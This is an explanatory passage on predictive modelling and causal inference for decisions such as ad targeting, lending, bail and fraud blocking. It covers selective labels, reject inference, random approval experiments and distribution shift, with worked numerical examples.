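The slightly biased records lead to far fewer mistakes than the experiment. Adding more of them would reduce the standard deviation further, and the firm would nearly always make the right decision, even though its estimate of the effect would still be biased. If the records understate the effect a lot, adding more of them makes the firm nearly always choose wrongly.

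Overstating the effect is harmless here only because the offer is worth sending. If the true effect were 0.5 points, records that overstated it by 1 point would give an average estimate of 1.5, and the firm would wrongly send the offer about 95% of the time. The firm also can't tell from the records which row of the table it is in, because the size of the bias depends on outcomes nobody saw. Confounded data can therefore be good enough for a decision, but a firm would need other evidence, most likely an experiment, to know that its own data are good enough.

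### Why outcomes are easier to learn than effects

A firm might do better by ignoring treatment effects and targeting its ads at the people most likely to buy. This works if those people also respond most to the ads, and if it is much easier to predict who is likely to buy than who will respond.

Predicting an outcome is usually much easier than predicting the effect of an action. Suppose that without an ad, 2% of one group and 1% of another buy, and that the ad raises these rates by a tenth, to 2.2% and 1.1%. To detect the 1-percentage-point difference between the two buying rates, the advertiser needs to observe about 1,200 people in each group. The ad's effects on the two groups differ by only 0.1 points, and detecting a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many people. An estimate of an effect is also noisier than an estimate of a rate, because the advertiser has to split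 each group in half and subtract one half's rate from the other's. This multiplies the required sample by about another four, so the advertiser needs nearly 500,000 people in each group.

Fernández-Loría and Provost tested the idea on data from Criteo, an advertising platform that had shown ads to a random 85% of 13,979,592 users. The data include 11 features for each user and whether the user converted, meaning that they did what the advertiser wanted, such as buying something. The researchers trained a causal tree, which divides users into groups so that the ad's effect differs as much as possible between groups, on 80% of the users, about 11.2 million people. They also trained an ordinary decision tree to predict whether a user would convert without seeing an ad, using only the people in that 80% who had not seen one, about 1.7 million.

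They then ranked the remaining 20% of users by each model's score and worked out how many would have converted if the platform had shown ads only to the top 10%, the top 20%, and so on. The ordinary decision tree did at least as well as the causal tree at every level of spending, even though it was trained only on users who had not been shown an ad and on less than a sixth of the data.

The test covers only one data set, and a single causal tree is a fairly basic method, so a better one might have closed the gap. Only 15% of the users were in the group that saw no ads, which made estimates of the effect noisier than in an evenly split experiment. But the result is unlikely to be a fluke of a small sample. Fernández-Loría and Provost explain that, in these data, the features that predict conversions also predict the ad's effect, and the signal is stronger for conversions.

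They cite other successes of outcome models. In an advertising campaign for a large food chain, showing ads to the most likely customers brought in 40% more prospective new customers than showing them to the general population. In a randomised test, a telecoms firm's churn model raised the top-up rate among likely leavers by more than 50%. Both results show that targeting on predicted outcomes can make a firm money, but neither compares it with targeting on predicted effects. They also cite an estimate that 35% of what people buy on Amazon comes from its recommendations. That is weaker evidence, because some of those people would presumably have bought the same product anyway, as eBay's regular users would.

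### Reminders for students

A trial with college students allows a direct comparison, and its result supports neither side completely. American students must renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural science organisation, sent a random selection of community college students extra emails and text messages urging them to do so before a June deadline. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) analyses the results for more than 53,000 students. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

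Text messages cost very little, but suppose the university could remind only half of its students. The intuitive choice is the students least likely to apply on their own, because they have the most to gain. The researchers tested this on the 25,167 students in the 2017 trial, half of whom had received reminders. They trained a model on the students who got no reminders to predict who would apply, and ranked everyone by its predictions. They also trained a causal forest, which averages 3,000 causal trees, to predict the treatment effect for each student. They scored each student only with models that had not trained on that student's results.

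| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to apply | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effect according to the causal forest | 68% (60–77%) |
| Those with the largest effect according to a simpler model | 75% (67–84%) |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need help most worked less well than sending them to students chosen at random, though still better than sending none. The researchers found no sign that the reminders discouraged anyone. The students least likely to apply responded less, perhaps because many of them were too far from applying for a text message to help. Those who had dropped out of college before the reminders went out, for example, responded much less than those still enrolled.

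Reminding the students most likely to apply worked fairly well, and it beat the causal forest when the budget covered a large share of the students. But starting with students who had a middling chance of applying worked best.

The simpler model in the last row of the table explains why. It combines an outcome prediction with one number from the experiment:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x, t) \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(x) - \beta t}}$$

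Here t is 1 if the student gets reminders and 0 if not, and α(x) is the student's score without reminders, which comes from the outcome model. β is how much the reminders add to the score, and it is the same for every student. This is the same formula that turns a lender's raw score into a probability of repayment.

β is the same for everyone, but its effect on the probability depends on the student's initial chance of applying. If β is 0.3, a student with a 50% chance rises to about 57%, one with a 5% chance rises to 6.6%, and one with a 95% chance rises to 96.2%. The reminders therefore raise the probability most for students whose initial chance is near 50%.

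This model beat the causal forest for the same reason that the outcome model did well on Criteo's data. The causal forest had to estimate an effect for every type of student from noisy differences, while the simpler model used the experiment to estimate little more than β. The assumption that β is constant could easily be wrong elsewhere. In simulations, Athey and colleagues found that the causal forest did better when effects varied a lot between students, and that a hybrid of the two models did nearly as well as the better one.

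Athey and colleagues therefore agree with Fernández-Loría and Provost more than it first appears. Outcome predictions were valuable in both studies. But those predictions could have justified starting with the least likely students, the most likely ones or those in the middle, and all three choices would have sounded reasonable before the experiment.

### When predicting the outcome is good enough

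Fernández-Loría and Provost list the conditions under which predicting outcomes is a reasonable substitute for predicting effects. Outcomes and effects should be correlated, as in retail, where marketing often has the most effect on customers who already spend a lot. Outcomes should be easier to estimate than effects, either because the firm has little data on people it has treated or because the effects are small and noisy. And the firm should only need to rank people, not estimate the size of the effect. They warn that outcome models have done badly at customer retention, where an offer can drive people away.

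If outcomes are much easier to estimate than effects, a moderate correlation between the two may be enough. The workplace inspections studied by Ludwig and his co-authors seem to meet all the conditions, since choosing workplaces by their predicted injury count averted almost as many injuries as choosing them by the estimated effect of an inspection.

It is easy to check whether a ranking is enough, and often it isn't. A company that can afford only 100 offers needs just a ranking, but one deciding how many offers to send has to know whether the hundredth offer pays for itself. It can't determine that from a churn score of 30%.

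The correlation between outcomes and effects is harder to check. Likely buyers responded most to Criteo's ads, students with intermediate predicted outcomes responded most to the reminders, and the customers most likely to leave reacted worst to the South American company's phone call. A firm with only outcome records could not have told which of these patterns applied to it.

Testing a targeting rule takes far fewer people than training a model to predict an action's effect on each person, because the test compares only a few large groups. The phone company could divide its customers into five bands by churn score, send the offer to a random half of each band, and see in which bands it prevents the most departures.

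Fernández-Loría, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Post-Processing of Predictive Models*, turn this into a general method that keeps the existing outcome model and uses a small experiment to correct its scores. The most cautious correction assumes that a higher score always means a larger effect, and uses the experiment only to estimate how large. It needs the least experimental data, but it can't change how customers are ranked, so it would not have helped with the students, where the largest effects were in the middle of the ranking. The most flexible correction uses the score as one more feature in a model of the effect. Other methods fall between these and adjust the scores only as far as the decision requires, for instance to decide which customers are worth an offer. In simulations and an advertising application, correcting the scores improved decisions. The cautious method worked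 best when experimental data were scarce, and the flexible ones when they were plentiful.

Most firms can sensibly start with the outcome model, because they already have the data for it, and then run an experiment within bands of predicted scores before using the model to choose whom to target. If the action could backfire, as it did in the retention trials, the experiment should come first.

### Judging the system by what it changes

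Liu and colleagues, writing in 2025 about automated decisions in areas such as education, health care and criminal justice, argue that developers should judge the whole system as an intervention. They see a prediction model as a change to how an organisation works, much like hiring more staff or rewriting its rules. Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with outcomes on held-out cases. Liu and colleagues also want them to measure how the predictions affect people's decisions and how those decisions affect outcomes, and to compare the results with those of what the organisation would otherwise have done.

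A good score on held-out cases can't replace that measurement, and neither can a comparison of outcomes before and after the system was introduced. New Jersey started using an algorithm to assess defendants awaiting trial in 2017, and its pretrial jail population later fell by 67%. Liu and colleagues caution that it is difficult to separate the effects of such tools from those of the wider reforms that often accompany them. The reforms complicate the comparison in the same way the festival did in the hotel example.

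Randomised trials give clearer answers, and some have found benefits. At Georgia State University, a six-year trial found that advising students based on data about their progress raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That figure measures the combined effect of the predictions and the advisers, and an equally accurate model might have achieved nothing if nobody had acted on its warnings.

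Even a model of treatment effects can have little influence on decisions. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study of a tool that recommended the job-support programme with the best estimated effect for each unemployed person. A randomly selected group of caseworkers saw the recommendations and mostly ignored them.

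## When outcomes are recorded only for some cases

The phone company that sends out discounts eventually learns whether each customer stayed, with or without an offer. A lender often learns only whether the applicants it approved repaid their loans. Refused applicants have no loan to repay, so their applications stay in the lender's records without a label. Researchers say such data have selective labels, a term that comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues.

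A payment company that blocks a suspicious card payment never finds out whether it stopped a thief or a customer making an unusually large purchase. An employer sees how well applicants do a job only if it hires them.

Sometimes most of the data is unlabelled. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. The company made 53,367 loans, and borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of them, or 16%. Nobody knows how many of the other 337,277 applicants would have defaulted. The default rate for everyone who applied could be anywhere from 2%, if all the rejected applicants would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have.

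### A thousand applicants with thin credit files

Suppose 1,000 people with thin credit files, meaning few past loans or credit cards, apply to a lender. Their recorded features are identical, so a model can't tell them apart. The lender's officers can, because they phone the applicants and ask about their work, but they don't enter the answers in the database.

| | Applicants | Defaults | Default rate | Does the lender know the outcome? |
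|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 | 5 | 5% | Yes |
| Refused | 900 | 270 (if approved) | 30% | No |
| All | 1,000 | 275 | 27.5% | No |

A model trained on the approved loans will predict a 5% default risk for any applicant with a thin file, when the true figure is 27.5%. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such a model estimates how often people with given features default if an officer has approved them. The lender needs the default rate among all applicants with those features.

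Let Y be 1 if the applicant would default, D be 1 if the officers approve, and X be the recorded features. The true risk is then:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X) \;=\; \underbrace{P(Y{=}1 \mid X, D{=}1)}_{5\%}\,\underbrace{P(D{=}1 \mid X)}_{0.1} \;+\; \underbrace{P(Y{=}1 \mid X, D{=}0)}_{\text{unknown}}\,\underbrace{P(D{=}0 \mid X)}_{0.9}$$

The lender knows every number on the right except the default rate of the people it refused. The total is 0.5% if that rate is 0% and 90.5% if it is 100%, and the records alone are consistent with anything in between.

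The mistake can be expensive. The lender earns $200 on a repaid loan and loses $1,800 on a default, so it should approve anyone whose risk of default is below 10%. If it replaces its officers with the model, it will approve the next 1,000 thin-file applicants, expecting to earn an average of $100 on each. Instead it will lose an average of $350 on each, or $350,000 in total. A held-out test would not reveal the problem, because the held-out loans also come from people the officers approved, and 5% of those default, as the model predicts. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent a lending model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

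More data of the same kind doesn't help. With a million applicants and 100,000 approvals, the margin of error on the 5% shrinks from about 4 percentage points to about 0.1, so the lender becomes more certain of the wrong number. The true risk could still be anywhere from 0.5% to 90.5%. If the officers recorded what they learned on the phone, the model could separate the two kinds of applicant.

The model goes wrong because the officers in this example are good at their job. The same thing can happen in hiring. If a firm hires people without a degree only when they are outstanding in the interview, those hires may perform as well as graduates. A model trained on the firm's records would then recommend hiring people without degrees as readily as graduates, regardless of how they did in the interview.

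### Weighting by the chance of approval

If the officers had used only information in the database, the lender could correct for their choices with arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 salaried and 1,000 self-employed people apply. The officers approve 800 of the salaried applicants, of whom 32 default (4%), and 100 of the self-employed, of whom 20 default (20%). The default rate among approved loans is 52 out of 900, or 5.8%, but self-employed people are underrepresented in this group, making up a ninth of it compared with half of all applicants.

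The remedy is to weight each approved case by one over its chance of approval:

$$w_i \;=\; \frac{1}{P(D{=}1 \mid x_i)}$$

Each salaried borrower counts as 1.25 people and each self-employed borrower as 10. The weighted number of defaults is 32 × 1.25 + 20 × 10 = 240 out of 2,000 applicants, or 12%. This estimate is correct if refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones of the same type. A flexible model with employment type as a feature would predict 4% for salaried applicants and 20% for self-employed ones even without weights, so here the weights matter mainly for testing and for models too simple to fit every group.

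Large weights also make the estimate noisier, because the result depends heavily on a few people. The usual measure of this is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 356, so the 900 weighted loans are only as informative as 356 unweighted ones.

The method fails for the thin-file applicants because the officers relied on information outside the database. Each of the 100 approved borrowers has a weight of 10, so the 5 defaults become 50 out of 1,000, and the weighted default rate is still 5%.

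Weighting also requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of approval. In 2012, LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 and funded none of the 180,903 applicants with lower scores, who made up 46% of the applications. Their weights would be undefined because calculating them would require dividing by zero.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest a partial remedy for missing outcomes, which is to assume that people are right about the cases they almost always reject. They tested it on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where staff investigate only some calls, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. One model predicted the staff's decisions, which exist for every call. When it gave a dismissed call less than a 5% chance of investigation, the researchers used the dismissal as its label. On the real data this hardly changed the accuracy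 scores, partly because few calls were so clear-cut. In a partly simulated version, where staff were always right to dismiss a call, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, and the extra labels fixed this.

The assumption is reasonable when experienced people agree after looking at each case. It is much weaker for LendingClub's minimum score, because the company refused everyone below 660 by rule and would have done so even if the rule were bad.

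### Reject inference

Lenders have long guessed the missing labels, a practice they call reject inference. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a default. Another, called parcelling, sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and assumes that those in each band would default somewhat more often than approved applicants in the same band. If the lender assumes that refused thin-file applicants are twice as risky as approved ones, it gets an overall risk of 9.5% and would still approve everyone. It would have to assume that they are six times as risky to get the right answer, and its records contain no evidence for that figure. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the practical benefits of reject inference questionable and notes that when refusals depend on unrecorded information, the lender can't test whether its method is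 appropriate.

A lender can run that test if it approves some applicants at random. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, did this for 1,967 applications. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 66% of these borrowers fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the normal way. Monedo usually approved 20–40% of applicants. If the two samples are otherwise comparable, between 73% and 84% of the applicants it refused would have fallen behind.

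Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on the normal approvals, corrected the training data in various ways, and tested the results on the random sample. These are some of their results:

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Chance of scoring a bad loan as riskier than a good one | Bad loans if the lender approves the safest 20–40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 66.8% | 31.4% |
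| Parcelling | 80.4% | 24.0% |
| Weighting | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Heckman's method | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| The researchers' own method | 81.7% | 22.1% |

Heckman's method models approval and repayment together and allows hidden factors to affect both. The researchers' own method uses a simple model to label the refused applicants it is most confident about, leaving out those who look least like approved borrowers. It then adds the labeled applicants to the training data and repeats the process. Even this method gained less than 2 percentage points on either measure, and most of the older methods were barely better than ignoring the problem.

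Correcting the test mattered more than correcting the training data. When the researchers tested a model only on approved loans, their estimate of the first measure in the table was off by about 12 points. They also tried a test that gives each refused applicant a random label, drawn from the probability of default in an earlier scoring model, then calculates the accuracy and averages it over many draws. This reduced the error to about 1 point. In their simulation, using this test to decide how many applicants to approve raised profit by about 8%.

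This probably worked because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so the database held nearly everything that had influenced them. In the thin-file example, a scoring model based on past approvals would give the refused applicants a 5% risk, and the improved test would repeat the original mistake.

Some statisticians look for a shadow variable, a feature that predicts repayment but had no influence on the approval. They could use it to work out how far approvals depended on hidden information. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalyses a published credit-scoring study that used this idea and finds no usable shadow variable in its data set or in a much larger one. He argues that this is inevitable, because a lender deciding whom to approve uses every feature it has that predicts repayment.

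Payment companies also have to guess whether the payments they blocked were fraudulent. *SR-Fraud* (2026) replayed past payments using proxy labels for the blocked ones. With the proxy labels, its system caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than a fixed model did, compared with 15.0 points more with the true labels. The system released the same type of blocked payment with either set of labels, although the paper cautions that the proxy does not show whether any individual blocked payment was fraudulent.

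### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a test, called contraction, that doesn't need the missing labels. It relies on some people approving more cases than others.

Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applications at random. The lenient one approves 800, of whom 80 default. The strict one approves 700, of whom 56 default. To test a model, the lender takes the lenient officer's 800 loans and removes the 100 that the model considers riskiest. If 40 of those 100 defaulted, the remaining 700 contain 40 defaults, compared with the strict officer's 56. The model has therefore chosen better than the strict officer at the same approval rate, and every outcome in the comparison is known. The officers may have used unrecorded information, but the lender doesn't need to know what it was.

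Contraction works only if the officers receive similar applicants, and it can't show what would happen if the lender approved more people than its most lenient officer does. It also depends on the officers disagreeing. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, which includes a field experiment on hiring software engineers, similarly concludes that an algorithm can correct more of the bias in past decisions when those decisions were noisy. Inconsistent recruiters sometimes hire the kind of person they usually reject, so the firm gets a few labels for such people.

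The best-known use of this idea is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. Judges in New York City decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and by law they should consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. This is an umbrella decision because jail clearly prevents people from skipping court. The data cover 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

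The researchers trained boosted trees on the released defendants' ages, charges and criminal records. Among the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, judges had released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

The judges may have recognised the risk and simply disliked jailing people. To check, the researchers compared lenient and stricter judges, since which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If they had jailed the riskiest of the people whom the lenient judges released, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing 6.6 points more. Only a third of the extra people they jailed came from the riskiest group.

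The lenient judges may have been unusually good at noticing things that aren't in the data, which would make the people they released safer than the data suggested. To test this, the researchers trained a model only on those people and applied it to people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had this skill, the model would have predicted too few failures, but its predictions were about right.

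Kleinberg and colleagues also simulated letting the algorithm make all the decisions. This is harder, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The researchers assumed these people would have behaved like similar people whom judges released. On that assumption, the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without more failures to appear.

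The same assumption fails for thin credit files, so the researchers tested an extreme alternative in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The algorithm still reduced either failures by about 14% or the number of people jailed by about 19%. The gains remain because most of them come from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released and whose outcomes are therefore known.

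The judges' private information may not have been very useful. The researchers trained another model to imitate the judges' decisions, and a rule based on that model did better than the judges. Unlike the loan officers in the thin-file example, who have useful private information, the New York judges seem to have been responding to details that didn't predict behaviour.

### Limiting what the hidden information can do

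A firm that can't compare decision-makers can still estimate risk by assuming limits on how much the hidden information matters. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops a general method for this. The user sets limits on how much the default rate of refused applicants can differ from that of approved applicants with the same features, and the method returns a range for the risk.

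For the thin files, the lender might assume that refused applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, and at most 30 percentage points riskier. The default rate among refused applicants is then between 5% and 35%, and the overall rate is between 5% and 32%. This range is much narrower than 0.5% to 90.5%, and it contains the true overall rate of 27.5%. If the lender assumed a gap of at most 10 points, the range would narrow to between 5% and 14% and exclude the true rate.

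The limits therefore need support from outside the lender's own loan records. Rambachan and colleagues mention two possible sources, which are refused applicants' repayment of other loans and differences between decision-makers who receive cases at random. They applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank and found that changing the assumed limits substantially changed which applicants appeared to be low or high risk. The bank's benchmark score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes if hidden information was ignored. The researchers calculated how much hidden information would make this difference disappear, and left users to judge whether that much was plausible.

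Applicants can also have information that the lender doesn't see. A label exists only if the lender approves the loan and the applicant accepts its terms, and applicants with better offers elsewhere may decline.

### Randomising who sees the recommendation

Most lenders and courts use algorithms to advise people, not to replace them. The New York simulation assumes that judges would follow the algorithm's ranking exactly, and the researchers say that only a pilot could show how many would. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how to run such a pilot without randomizing the bail decisions themselves. A person still decides each case, but the pilot randomly selects the cases in which that person sees the algorithm's recommendation.

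The method can measure changes in unobserved mistakes. Suppose loan officers see a score for 1,000 randomly chosen applications and no score for another 1,000. Each group contains about the same unknown number, N, of people who would default.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 650 |
| Approved, and defaulted | 60 | 55 |
| Refused | 400 | 350 |
| Refused, but would have defaulted | N − 60 | N − 55 |
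| Refused, but would have repaid | 460 − N | 405 − N |

The lender can't work out how many good applicants it turned away in either group, but the difference between the groups is 55 whatever N is. So the score prevented about 55 refusals of good applicants and prevented 5 defaults. This calculation works only if the score affects repayment only through the officer's decision. It would fail if officers also charged more to people with bad scores.

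Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool used there scores defendants on nine factors covering age and criminal history, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signature. In the interim data, a judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and did not see it in 943. Seeing it raised the judge's agreement with the tool by only 5.6 percentage points and did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

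They also asked how the tool would have done on its own, which the trial didn't test directly. D'Amour (2025), *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on their paper, uses a lending example to show why this is harder. The repayment record shows who was right when officers approved a loan that the model would have refused, but there is no record when they refused one that the model would have approved. The more such refusals there are, the wider the range of possible results for the model. In Dane County the range was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judge about failures to appear and new violent crime. In particular, it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble.

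This shows that a firm shouldn't count on simulated gains until it has watched its own staff use the tool. It doesn't refute the New York study, which tested a different algorithm.

### Approving a few at random

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. In the thin-file example, suppose the lender approves 100 of the 900 people its officers turned down. About 70 repay and earn the lender $14,000, while 30 default and cost it $54,000, so the 100 labels cost a net $40,000, or $400 each. The lender learns that refused applicants default about 30% of the time, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Its range for the default rate among all thin-file applicants narrows from 0.5–90.5% to roughly 19–36%.

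The lender needs less precision than that to decide whether to approve everyone. With 30 random approvals, the expected cost is $12,000 and the margin of error is about 16 points, still small enough to show that the refused group is well above the 10% threshold. Either experiment would cost far less than the $350,000 the lender was about to lose on its next 1,000 applicants.

The cost of approving refused applicants at random depends on how many of them would default. If only 8% would, the lender would earn an average of $40 on each random approval and learn that it had been turning away profitable customers.

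Random approval also fixes the problems with weighting. Because the lender sets the chance of approval, it knows the chance exactly, and hidden information can't have influenced the choice. The lender can also vary the chance, approving, say, 20% of applicants just beyond its threshold and 1% of those far beyond it. It then weights the approved applicants in the two groups by 5 and 100, respectively. This keeps the cost down, but the results for the riskiest applicants will be noisy.

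Few lenders have published such trials. Besides Monedo's, First Macro Bank ran one with three-month loans to small businesses around Manila at an annualised interest rate of 60%, according to *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation*. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, reports that the bank used credit-scoring software to find 1,601 applicants with middling scores, then approved 1,272 of them at random and refused the other 329. The trial was meant to measure what the loans did for borrowers, but the same design gives a lender labels for applicants close to the line between approval and refusal, where it most needs them, though none for applicants with very low scores.

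For card payments, the experiment can be much cheaper. Suppose a payment company blocks 10,000 payments a month, averaging $60 each, and lets a random 100 of them through. If 40 turn out to be fraudulent, the company loses about $2,400. It learns that about 60% of the payments it blocks are legitimate, give or take 10 points, so its merchants are losing about 6,000 genuine sales a month.

These experiments can harm other people as well as the company. A borrower who defaults may struggle to get credit for years, and a court could hardly release dangerous defendants to collect data. Applicants and fraudsters also change, so the data from one round of random approvals goes out of date. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) proposes keeping some randomness in the decision rule permanently. That would also help a lender that retrains its model on the loans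 the model approved, the situation studied in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026).

### Decisions nobody has tried

For LendingClub applicants with scores below 660, there were no lenient officers to compare and no accidental approvals to weight. A model trained on the company's loans will still produce a prediction for someone with a score of 600 by extending the pattern it found above 660. De-Arteaga and her colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a model can't learn anything about a group whose labels it never sees.

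Every new product or market starts with no recorded outcomes. A firm can borrow labels from something similar, such as last year's version of the product or sales in a neighbouring country, but it can't tell from its own records whether the similarity holds.

Prices are a good illustration because the features look simple. The hotel that tested two prices on ordinary nights filled 60 rooms at $100 and 57 at $110. Its manager is now considering $200. If the hotel loses three bookings for every $10 it adds to the price, it will fill 30 rooms and bring in $6,000. If it loses 5% of its bookings each time the price rises by 10%, it will fill about 41 rooms and bring in $8,200. Both rules match the results at the two tested prices exactly, so another thousand nights at $100 and $110 would not help the manager choose between them. Both could also be wrong, and the hotel might fill only 20 rooms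 at $200.

If the manager assumes only that a higher price never attracts more guests, she can conclude only that the hotel would fill between 0 and 57 rooms at $200 and bring in between $0 and $11,400. To find out more, she will have to charge $200 on a few ordinary nights.

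## When the data change over time

If the hotel manager tests a price of $200 this year and a rival hotel opens across the road next spring, her results will be out of date. Any labelled example can go out of date in this way, because it records what happened under the conditions at the time. When conditions change, the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on, which statisticians call distribution shift. Whether a firm needs new labels to correct the model depends on what has changed.

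### Three kinds of shift

There are two ways to split the distribution of features x and labels y:

$$p(x,y) \;=\; p(x)\,p(y \mid x) \;=\; p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Here p(x) is the mix of cases, and p(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given type of case. In the other split, p(y) is how common each label is overall, and p(x | y) is the mix of cases with a given label. Each kind of shift changes one factor, while the other factor in that split stays the same.

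| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift ("covariate" is another word for feature) | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | A company that sold mainly to established customers starts invoicing many new ones, who have always paid late more often |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | Thieves obtain a batch of stolen card numbers, so fraud becomes five times as common, but each fraudulent payment looks like the earlier ones |
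| Concept shift | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | In a recession, applicants with the same income and debts as last year's default more often |

Real changes usually combine several kinds of shift. A recession also brings a lender more applicants who have just lost a job, which adds covariate shift to the concept shift. A company that knows only that late payments have gone up can't tell which kind of shift it is facing, because the overall share can rise, as in the invoice example, even when no type of customer behaves differently.

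### What a firm can correct without new labels

Covariate shift is the easiest to handle. The average loss on each type of case is the same as before, so the firm only has to count the types in their new proportions. It does this by weighting each old case by how much more common its type has become:

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\;\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\right]$$

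Suppose the invoice company has 1,000 test invoices. Its model is wrong on 45 of the 900 that went to established customers and on 20 of the 100 that went to new ones, an error rate of 6.5%. Next month, half of the invoices will go to new customers. Each test invoice to an established customer therefore counts as 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, of an invoice, and each one to a new customer counts as 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted errors are 25 + 100 = 125 out of 1,000, so the company should expect an error rate of 12.5%, which it can calculate without any outcomes from next month.

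With hundreds of features, nobody can count types of case like this. A common method is to train a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives a case an 80% chance of being new, cases like it are four times as common as they were, so its weight is 4. The method fails when the new cases have no old counterparts. If the company starts selling in Brazil, where it has never sent an invoice, no weight can make up for the missing examples.

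A firm can also correct for label shift. Suppose a payment company's model catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments. If frauds and legitimate payments each look the same as before, those two rates still hold. When the fraud rate is q, the share of payments the model flags is:

$$0.8\,q + 0.01\,(1-q)$$

If that share rises from 1.08% to 1.40%, the fraud rate has risen from 0.1% to about 0.5%. The company can then multiply the odds of fraud for each payment by about five, which raises a predicted risk of 10% to 36%. These calculations rely heavily on the assumption. If Christmas shopping made legitimate payments look more suspicious, the model would flag more of them, and the company would wrongly conclude that fraud had risen.

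Nothing similar works for concept shift. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications with the same features as last year's. If the economy holds up, 5% of the applicants will default, and if it doesn't, 12% will. The applications are identical in both cases and the outcomes haven't happened yet, so the lender can't calculate from the applications which default rate to expect.

Sometimes the problem is a missing feature. If the lender's records cover two earlier recessions, the lender can add the unemployment rate as a feature, and the recession becomes a shift towards a kind of case already in the training data. This works only if the past data include similar conditions.

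### When labels are missing as well

A lender that expands into a new city has two problems at once. The new applicants differ from the old ones, and it knows the outcomes of only those old applicants it approved. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, show how to estimate a model's error in this situation before anyone uses it. Let D be 1 if the old case has a recorded outcome and 0 if not, and let π(x) be the chance that a case of that type had one. Then:

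$$R_{\text{new}}(f) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\cdot\ell\big(f(x),y\big)\right]$$

If self-employed people are 2.5 times as common among the new applicants, and the lender used to approve one in ten of them, each approved self-employed borrower gets a weight of 2.5 × 10 = 25. To reduce the noise from such large weights, Ulichney and Coston train a second model to predict the loss from the features, average its predictions over the new cases, and use the weights only to correct that model's mistakes. The remaining error depends on the product of the errors in the weights and in the second model, so it is small if both are reasonably good.

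They tested the method on records from a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in American hospitals. They trained a model at a hospital with fairly typical patients, then estimated its error at three others whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. The main experiment used real patients but simulated outcomes, so the true error was known. Correcting for both the different patients and the missing labels gave the least bias at all three hospitals, while correcting for only one could give a misleading answer. Once noise was taken into account, however, a single correction did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the results at the third were too uncertain to show which method was best.

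The method assumes that p(y | x) is the same in both places and that the recorded features explain whose outcomes are missing. Neither assumption can be checked from the data. When Ulichney and Coston changed p(y | x) in a simulation, every method they compared became more and more biased.

### Tests that split the data by time

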